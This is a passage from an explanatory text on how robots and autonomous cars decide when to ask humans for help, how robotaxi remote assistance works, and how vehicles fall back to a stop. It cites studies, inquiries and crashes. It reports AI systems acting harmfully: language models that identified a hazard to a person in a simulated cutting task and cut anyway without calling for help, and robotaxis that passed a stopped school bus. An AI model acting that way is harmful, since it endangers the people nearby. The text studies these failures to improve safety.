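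Repeated looks can also create false confidence. Suppose a camera tells steel from stoneware correctly 80% of the time, and the robot starts at 50% for each. One image that indicates steel raises the probability of steel to 80%. If the software treats five such images as independent, the probability rises to 99.9%. But if the same reflection caused all five results, the last four images add no information and the probability should stay at 80%. At 99.9%, the robot would stop looking, although it still had a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

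The prediction step of the loop should therefore estimate how likely a new view is to repeat the old error. A view from the other side of the bowl, or a touch with a metal sensor, may be more useful than ten more images from the same spot. If the designer can't estimate how far the errors overlap, a cautious choice is to count similar images as one.

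## Deciding when to ask a human and what to ask

When only the user knows the answer, as with the two blue cups, the robot needs a rule for deciding when a question is worth the interruption. It also has to word the question so that the answer determines what it should do.

### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a rule called KnowNo, which later work often uses as its point of comparison. In their main example, someone tells a robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot proceeds as follows:

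1. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D.
2. The software adds a fifth, E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
4. The software keeps every option that scores above a threshold, which conformal prediction has set using practice scenarios.
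5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a human to choose.

Suppose the options for the two bowls score 0.44 and 0.41 and the threshold is 0.21. Both options score above the threshold, so the robot keeps them and asks which bowl. Scoring each option by a single letter avoids penalizing longer options. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so longer sentences tend to score lower whether or not they are right.

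If the human always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot goes wrong only when its set of options leaves out the right one. If the threshold is calibrated so that the set includes the right option at least 85% of the time, the robot will therefore take the right step in at least 85% of scenarios like those used for calibration.

Ren and colleagues tested this on an arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes (target 75%) and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen (target 85%). They compared it with a simpler rule that selects options, starting with the most probable, until their scores add up to a chosen total. They tuned the simpler rule to get about as many plans right as their method, so the two differ mainly in how often the robot asked.

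| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

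Asking helped a lot, but it took many questions. In the kitchen, asking 67 questions per 100 tasks led to 25 more of those tasks being completed, or about 2.7 questions for each extra success. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might need to ask less often.

A worse language model also makes the robot ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the answers labelled D and E, 87% of the plans were still right, but the robot would have asked a human for help in 86% of tasks.

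### Which ambiguities call for a question

The bowl example mixes two kinds of doubt. The user may prefer one bowl, but only the plastic one is safe in a microwave, and a robot with the right knowledge could work that out without asking. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, separate such cases in a set of 1,000 pairs of written kitchen instructions. One instruction in each pair is clear and the other is ambiguous. For example, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", when there is also a glass mug. The ambiguous instructions fall into three groups:

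- **Preferences (42%)**, such as which mug to use. The robot should always ask.
- **Common sense (42.5%)**, such as what to toast bread in. The robot should know.
- **Safety (15.5%)**, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should usually know, but an obvious question is more acceptable here.

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and four other methods with four language models. The robot typically either never asked or always asked. When an ambiguous instruction was paired with a clear one, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous one in 16% of pairs with GPT-4 and 40% with Llama-3-8B. The best combination of method and model reached 44%. The researchers write that most methods scored below 10%, which contradicts their own table. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually matched the user's intention better than the methods that used conformal prediction.

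Badly calibrated scores would explain both why a robot never asks and why it always asks. If a model gives 95% to its first choice nearly every time, only that option passes the threshold, and the robot never asks. If those confident choices are often wrong, conformal prediction has to set the threshold close to zero to include the correct option as often as required. Almost every option then passes, and the robot always asks.

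These were older models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The test also counts any question about safety as a mistake, although Ivanova and colleagues accept that some are reasonable. But the test shows that KnowNo's early results depended on easy tasks. On the original kitchen instructions, which involve one step and three or four objects, Ivanova and colleagues got a 79% success rate with GPT-3.5, close to the original result.

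### When the doubt is not in the wording

KnowNo assumes that its list of objects is right, but a robot can understand "bring me the hairspray" and still pick up the disinfectant. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of such errors without relying on the vision-language model's own confidence. Their software finds similar images and instructions in a labelled collection and checks how often the model was right about those. Three correct answers out of five and 60 out of 100 both suggest an accuracy of about 60%, but the first estimate is much less certain because it is based on so few similar cases.

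Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real robot with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". The robot could ask questions or move objects that were in the way. Three versions of their system failed in 2, 10 and 11 of 70 trials. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, failed in 29 when it decided for itself when to ask, and in 31 when it also used the new system's object detection and grasping. The version that failed only twice used GPT-5.1 to word its questions, so the model could ask good questions but was bad at deciding when they were necessary.

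Many vision-language models don't give access to their internal probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker version of KnowNo that used confidence figures the model generated as text. This version found only a few more of the right objects than asking about objects at random. A designer using such a model can instead have it answer many times and count how often each answer appears, as one of the methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested does.

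Sometimes a robot should try to get a better view before it asks a question. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave a robot arm with a camera nine tasks, such as finding a particular box of medicine. Two methods that asked questions from a fixed view succeeded in the seven tasks where the target was visible at the start and failed in the two where it was not. A system that could also move the camera succeeded in all nine, but it needed 16 camera moves to tell two volumes of a book apart, which the other methods did with one question.

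A robot may also find the answer in sensor data it hasn't checked. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulated an arm that dropped things because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. Software could identify the cause 99% of the time from force measurements, but at most 55% of the time from images. A robot that drops a cup should therefore check its force data before taking up a person's time by asking why.

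Finally, the robot may understand the request and see the scene well but be unable to do the task. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), software predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words, and adds "none of the above" as a further option. If several options pass the threshold, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a human to take over the arm and correct the movement. In a task with cups, humans controlled the arm about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in.

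### What to ask

The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. Two of the versions Zhang and colleagues tested differed only in the model that worded the questions, and one failed in 11 of 70 trials while the other failed in 2 of 70.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) recommends tying each doubt to a particular statement and to the decision that depends on it. When a robot is deciding whether to microwave a bowl, the statement is that the bowl contains no metal. The robot should therefore ask "Is the white bowl safe to microwave?", because the answer determines what it should do. "Which bowl would you like?" is a poor question because the user might choose by size and name the metal one.

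The same principle rules out questions whose answers would all lead to the same action. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that doesn't know which obstacles it can get past. The robot works out the best path for each combination of passable and impassable obstacles, and arranges these paths in a decision tree that branches on the human's answer about each obstacle. If the best path avoids a pile of boxes, the robot has no reason to ask about them.

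When a robot is unsure which object the user wants, it can name the remaining options and the feature that separates them. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes software that asks about the feature with the highest information gain. If three books are the same size but red, orange and white, asking about colour identifies the book, while asking about size reveals nothing. When features tie, the software picks the one that people remember best. In a survey of 1,200 people, this was usually printed text or colour, while size and material ranked low.

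Online participants then saw a scene and answered three questions about it, each produced by a different method. The software identified the right object 88.5% of the time when it had chosen the feature in this way, 79.4% when a vision-language model worded the question freely, and 73.7% when the model had to choose a single feature itself. The test used scenes in which a single well-chosen feature could identify the object, which favours the first method, and it did not involve a robot.

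The robot should also tell the user what it has and hasn't seen. In Liu and Yang's tests, one fixed-view method could only ask about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The system with the movable camera could name all three medicines after a closer look, so the user could ask for something for the stomach instead of describing a position. In another scene, the same system said that the medicine the user had named was not in view. The user repeated the name, and the robot kept searching until it found the box.

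The software also has to use unexpected answers. A robot using one method asked whether the user meant the colourful object. The user replied with the name of a medicine, and the robot repeated the question.

While the robot waits for an answer, it needs a safe action that fits every remaining option. It can open the microwave door, because either bowl would need that. An arm holding a full pan should put the pan down before asking, and a car should stop short of the water while it waits. The designer also has to decide what the robot should do if nobody answers. Leaving both bowls on the counter means a cold lunch, but a wrong guess could start a fire.

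### Asking too often and too seldom

Pathak and Krishna worked out when the robot in their simulation should ask a human. They assign a cost of 1 to the right repair, 11 in total to a wrong one and 3 to a question. The simulated human is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% it should act, because its expected cost is 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts. The robot should ask when its diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. That threshold falls to 24% if a question costs 6, and if a question costs 10 the robot should never ask.

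The six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this logic. They asked about as often when a question cost four times as much. The layout of the prompt had a larger effect. In three of the combinations of model and failure type, the models said that the cause could not be determined 78% to 100% of the time when that option was listed last, but 0% to 6% of the time when it was listed first. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. The models were all fairly small and open, so larger ones may do better.

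Over-asking is easy to detect because the user notices at once and the log contains many questions where the human mostly just confirmed what the robot was about to do. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, having the model reason step by step before it scored the options made it ask questions in nearly 100% of cases, including clear ones. People may start to say yes without looking, which makes the necessary questions useless too.

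The log doesn't show when the robot should have asked a question but didn't. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) includes a simulated fruit-cutting task in which the robot could call for help. GPT-4o identified a hazard to a person and cut anyway, without calling for help, in 12 of 100 episodes. GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model did so in all 100. To find such errors in a deployed robot, someone has to check a sample of the actions it took without asking and record how often users correct them.

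A single score that combines accuracy with how often a robot asks questions can rank a less accurate robot higher. *PACT* (2026) divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every step scores 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. The second robot might be the better choice for fetching books, but not for fetching medicine, where mistakes are more dangerous.

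*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test for software agents, instead combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of missing facts that the agent asked about. If five facts are missing, an agent that asks ten questions and covers four of the facts has shares of 0.4 and 0.8, which combine to 0.53. An agent that asks one useful question has shares of 1 and 0.2, which combine to 0.33. This score penalizes silence as well as needless questions, but it still weights every missing fact equally.

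Questions can also affect how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered a chat assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check its responses, although they didn't rate those responses as significantly more useful. If robots' questions have the same effect, a user who has just told a robot which mug to use may be less likely to notice that it is pouring the wrong drink.

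### When the list is incomplete or the answer is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee applies to the choice of a step. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it extends to the whole task only if the list of objects is right, the robot can carry out the step and the human answers correctly. In the office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target.

Option E covers cases where the language model's four suggestions omit the right step. If E and another option both pass the threshold, the robot asks, and the human can name the missing step. But the guarantee is an average across scenarios, so it can hold even if option E never helps. Suppose the suggestions omit the right step in 10% of scenarios and E passes the threshold in none of them. The robot still meets its 85% target if its set contains the right step in 94.4% of the other scenarios (0.9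 × 0.944 ≈ 0.85).

KnowNo also relies on the human to halt the robot if none of the options it offers is right, but people may not do this. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, the medicine the user wanted was out of view. A robot with a fixed camera asked about one of the visible boxes, the user said yes, and the robot chose the wrong medicine.

If the object detector misses the plastic bowl, the language model will probably suggest only the metal one. The guarantee covers this mistake if the designers ran the same detector on the practice scenarios but labelled the right step according to what was really on the counter. Missed objects then count as errors during calibration, and the threshold allows for them. The guarantee doesn't cover the mistake if the designers took the detector's list as the truth.

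When the human can be wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls by up to the share of tasks in which the robot asks and gets a wrong answer. If coverage is 85%, the robot asks in 67% of tasks, and the human is wrong 10% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.10, or about 78%. Lowering the threshold may not make up the difference, because the robot then asks more questions and gets more wrong answers. A robot that always asked could succeed only as often as the human was right.

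A designer can instead treat the user's answer as evidence. If each of the two bowls is equally likely to be the metal one, and a user who is right 90% of the time says the white bowl is safe, there is still a 10% chance that it is metal. That may be too high a risk for a microwave, so the robot should check the bowl with a metal sensor before heating the soup.

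## Getting timely and correct answers from humans

As the flooded-road example showed, a remote human's answer is useful only if it is accurate enough and comes soon enough. A robotaxi company has to meet both conditions with a small staff, even when hundreds of cars need help at once.

### From question to answer

Waymo described its process in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating the industry's use of remote staff. A request goes roughly as follows:

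1. The car meets a situation that its software finds ambiguous and sends a question. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system assigns the question to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer or suggests a path. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself, and it usually resolves the question before the agent replies.
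4. The car's software checks the advice against current conditions, then uses or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which can come from any car.

Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds". Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. Others arise in emergencies, which only a senior team in the United States handles. For example, the NTSB reported that after the Santa Monica collision, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

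Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provided 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never paused, that leaves less than two minutes of agent time per ride, so they can't have been watching every car continuously.

About half the agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds from the US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. The difference hardly matters for a question that takes a human several seconds to answer.

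### Remote driving

Delay matters much more if the human steers. According to the company's letter, Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, but only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker.

Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

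The table compares the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned. The delays come from his office's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and the rest comes from the companies' letters.

| Company | One-way delay | Can a remote human drive? | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Not given | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
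| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No | Makes a controlled stop |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Looks for a place to pull over |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No | Can pull over by itself |

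Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, Tesla's speed limit for remote driving, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. The report found no research that sets a similar limit on delays in remote assistance.

Remote driving also takes more of a human's time than answering a question. An answer takes seconds, but an agent who drives a car to the kerb can do nothing else until it gets there. Remote driving is therefore more useful when one car is stranded than when hundreds are.

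### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked each company how often its cars need human help and how often that help changes what a car does. All seven declined to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because the cars resolve most of them without a human's answer.

That is a fair objection to the raw number, but not to Markey's second question, about the share of requests in which a human changed the car's plan. That share would show how much the fleet's safety record depends on people. Motional did disclose that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests that its software got better at avoiding obstacles, but the figures don't show how often the cars ask for help overall.

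The report also criticizes Waymo, the only one of the seven with agents overseas, for the longer delay when agents answer from the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second matters little because answers take seconds anyway. Markey's other objection, that these agents hold Philippine driving licences, is stronger, because an agent who has never driven in the United States may misjudge what an American sign or signal requires. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate, but it has not published their error rates.

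Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency".

### The San Francisco blackout

Humans can be slow to answer when many cars ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked a human to confirm first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, these requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

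The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more. One car can stop several times, so the number of stalled cars may be lower than the roughly 1,600 that some accounts give. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, a city spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Futurism.

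The stopped cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026). In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Before Waymo explained the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected everything the agents recommended, or the company might have sorted and assigned requests badly when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's account fits the third cause best, although it leaves out how the company decided which requests to answer first.

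Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first achieves nothing. A system that answers requests strictly in order of arrival can therefore waste its agents' time when they are already short of it.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. After the larger outage, it began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also trained more staff for the emergency hotline and created a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase capacity.

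### Why the wait grows so quickly

A backlog forms when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, as this example with invented demand illustrates. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, they are busy 71% of the time and cars get answers quickly. At 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 160 every minute. After ten minutes, 1,600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 1,600 / 140, or about 11.4 minutes.

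The delay also outlasts the surge. If demand falls back to 100 a minute, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so they need another 40 minutes to clear it. If confusing scenes increase the time per answer to 45 seconds, capacity drops to 93 a minute, and even ordinary demand creates a backlog.

The example slightly exaggerates the problem, because a car waiting at one dark signal can't ask about the next. If each car has one open question at a time, the backlog can't exceed the number of cars, but it reaches that limit when every car is stopped, waiting for an answer.

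On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked truck or an odd traffic cone. If these independent requests average 100 a minute, the count typically varies by about 10 either way, and a minute with more than 140 is very rare. This ordinary variation can't be used to predict how many requests will arrive together in a blackout, so a company that relies on months of such data could mistakenly conclude that 70 agents are plenty.

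Hiring enough agents for the worst day is expensive. The company in this example would need 150 to handle 300 requests a minute, and they would be idle two thirds of the time at normal demand. It would be much cheaper for one human to confirm the power failure and send that answer to every car in the area. Waymo's update seems to do something similar.

### The school bus in Austin

A fast answer can still be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

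The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

The car had already stopped correctly when it received the answer that led it to break the law. The question was meant as a precaution, but the car would have obeyed the law if it had asked nobody and waited for the bus to leave.

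NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Both explanations look weak, since the agent was in the United States and the typical delay from there is 150 milliseconds. The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. "Are the stop arms out?" would have been harder to misread.

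Waymo had told NHTSA a month earlier that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after its cars had passed school buses. Software that helps a car recognize a bus doesn't help if the car then accepts a wrong answer from a human. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that investigators are also looking at another case in Austin, on 25 March, although it is not clear whether a remote agent was involved.

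### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this.

The claim is plausible for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path around a parked truck, the software can check that path against everything the sensors detect and reject it if it looks unsafe. Waymo describes a case in which a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

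The companies' claim covers advice that conflicts with what the car detects, but not a wrong answer about something the car can't determine for itself. A car asks whether a bus has active signals because it lacks enough evidence to tell. A collision check wouldn't have helped in Austin either, because the lane was clear. The law makes drivers stop anyway because a child may run out from in front of the bus, where the car can't see.

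Making cars more sceptical of human answers can leave them stuck. A car that accepts an answer only when its software already agrees gains nothing by asking, and it could sit in traffic while an agent repeatedly tells it, correctly, that it can go.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a human who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. Waymo replies that its software remains in charge and that the human's answer is only one input. In Austin, the software controlled the steering and speed, but the human's answer apparently determined whether the car would go. Koopman concludes that the company has to show that the car and the human are safe together, which seems right whatever the human's role is called.

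### Designing for late and wrong answers

A car needs a default action for when no answer comes. Most of the companies' letters describe what happens if the connection fails, but a question can also go unanswered during a backlog because nobody is free. Aurora's broader safety requirement is that its trucks must remain safe if a human doesn't respond "for whatever reason". A time limit on each question would cover both cases.

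The right default when no answer arrives depends on the question. At a dark signal, a car that has waited 30 seconds could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross when it is clear. A car stopped for a school bus should stay where it is until the bus folds in its stop arms. If the default is to pull over, the car needs a suitable place to stop.

The company can also limit how many questions its cars send. If 60% of the 300 requests a minute in the example come from cars that could safely proceed anyway, dropping those leaves 120 a minute, which the 70 agents can handle. If the system told a car the expected wait, the car could decide for itself whether to ask. At the flooded road, an answer was worth about three minutes of waiting, so a car that expects to wait 11 minutes should take the detour without asking. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and can take robotaxis out of service,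 bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre.

For dangerous answers, the system can require a second opinion. Suppose the car in Austin put the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) After one "No", the probability of active signals is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%.

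If illegally passing the bus has a penalty of 1,000 and waiting for it to leave has a penalty of 20, the car should go only when the probability that passing is illegal is below 2%. One "No", even from a very reliable agent, is not enough to get below that threshold. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to about 0.4%, and the car could go.

A "Yes" keeps the car where it is, so it needs no second opinion. If only 5% of answers would let the car do something dangerous, having a second agent check those answers adds just 5% to the agents' work. The second agent must not see the first one's answer and should preferably have a different camera view, because an unclear image that misled the first agent may well mislead the second.

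Training can reduce the errors, and the companies' letters describe much of it. Motional's training programme takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations for later training. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

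Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. These goals can conflict, particularly when there is a backlog and a quick "No" gets the next car moving. A company could check whether agents are sacrificing correctness for speed by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work. Some of these scenes should show situations where a mistake is most dangerous, such as a school bus with its stop arm out, so that the company can measure the error rate for them separately from an average dominated by easy questions.

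### California's rules for remote staff

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's office (2026) said the senator would introduce a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, transmission delays and reporting. California adopted its own rules on 28 April 2026.

California requires remote staff to have training and a valid driving licence, according to the state Assembly's Transportation Committee. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) confirmed to the committee that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines. Remote staff must also be able to immobilize a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. The rules limit working hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks but not of cars. Under the DMV's rules for deployed vehicles, the requirements for remote staff apply to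 commercial services as well as tests.

Other provisions address problems San Francisco had during the blackout. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an emergency area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

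The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from cars. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers to first responders, so a company will probably need separate hotline staff to meet the limit in another blackout.

The rules require a company to submit a safety case to the regulator before driverless testing or deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that the company's system is acceptably safe. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to describe what triggers a car's request for remote help, how long responses take, the average and maximum transmission delays, how the company tested that its operations can cope with those delays, and how it trains its remote staff. Separate reports on immobilized vehicles will cover some of the cases in which remote help was not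 enough.

The same rules define a remote assistant as someone who gives a vehicle information or advice, and a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving task in real time. The driving task, as defined, includes recognizing and classifying objects and events, so an agent who tells a car whether a school bus has active signals arguably fits both definitions, which is close to Koopman's point. But the DMV probably meant physical control, since its examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear.

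## Stopping without creating a new danger

When looking again has not resolved the uncertainty and no human has answered in time, a vehicle usually has to stop. A gentle stop takes more room and more knowledge of the surroundings than an abrupt one, and a car that is stopping because its perception is inconclusive may lack that knowledge.

### The order of fallback manoeuvres

The table lists the choices for a car at 65 mph (29 m/s), from the gentlest to the most abrupt. The distances exclude reaction time and are based on braking at 2 m/s² for slowing down and pulling over, 3 m/s² for a stop in the lane, and 7 m/s² for hard braking.

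| Manoeuvre | Distance needed | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down to 45 mph | 110 m | How fast the traffic behind is approaching |
| Leave the road | Often several kilometres | The way to the next exit, and that the car can still drive there safely |
| Pull over | 210 m | That there is a gap in any lane it crosses, and an empty shoulder wide enough for the car |
| Stop in lane | 140 m | Where the lane goes, and whether drivers behind will see the car in time |
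| Brake hard | 60 m | That the danger ahead is worse than a collision from behind |

The car should normally respond to doubt with the gentlest manoeuvre that is sufficient and that it can still carry out. In fog, it could slow down and leave the freeway at the next exit. If it detects a dark shape 80 metres ahead, its only option is to brake hard, which takes about 75 metres with a reaction time of half a second.

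Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its cars' fallbacks by how much driving ability remained, according to an engineering inquiry it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. A car with a more serious fault pulled over. If a car lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and if it lost the whole system, it braked quickly in its lane. In the last three cases, a field team had to fetch the car.

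This ranking deals with malfunctions, but perception can be inconclusive even when every part works. A car that falls back only after a fault will then carry on as normal. The designer therefore also needs to let measures of uncertainty, such as a failure detector's alarm, trigger the fallbacks.

The same doubt can rule out gentler manoeuvres, such as pulling over. If raindrops on a lens hide what is ahead, they may also hide a person changing a tyre on the shoulder. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping in the lane has a penalty of 20, and pulling over has a penalty of 2 if the shoulder is empty and 500 if someone is there. Pulling over has the lower expected penalty only if the chance that someone is there is below about 3.6%, and a car with blurred cameras may be unable to establish that.

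A designer can reduce the problem by having the software look for stopping places continuously while the sensors work well. If a car travelling at 65 mph sees an empty stretch of shoulder 200 metres ahead just before its cameras fail, it can reach that stretch in about seven seconds. Someone could pull in before then, but stopping there is less risky than stopping on a shoulder the car never saw. A map can show where there are shoulders further ahead, but not whether a broken-down truck is standing on one.

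Slowing down early also makes later choices easier. Hard braking from 45 mph takes 29 metres instead of 60. But slowing down isn't enough on its own, because a car can still go on into the hazard, as one did when it slowed and then drove into the San Antonio flood.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The inquiry gives this sequence, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her:

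- **2.9 before:** A human driver in the next lane hits the woman, who is crossing against the signal, at about 22 mph.
- **0.78 before:** She lands in the Cruise car's lane.
- **0:** The car hits her at 18.6 mph, a quarter of a second after it sent the command to brake.
- **1.78 after:** The car stops.
- **1.83 after:** It starts moving again in order to pull over, and reaches up to 7.7 mph.
- **5.8 after:** It detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others, treats this as a fault and begins to stop.
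- **8.8 after:** It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car moved again because its software had misidentified where the impact was. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a side collision. The software distinguished between the two using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg. Because the leg was bent towards the next lane, the software placed her at the car's side.

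A map error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even after a side collision. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It also found that the software's trouble classifying the woman did not affect what the car did after the collision, because Cruise had programmed the car to treat anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Cruise apparently made no similar allowance for doubt about where she was, and misjudging her location turned out to be more dangerous than misclassifying her.

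Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. The Cruise car paused for a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and one of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". A pause of about ten seconds might have given a human time to keep the car where it was. Exponent similarly wrote that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

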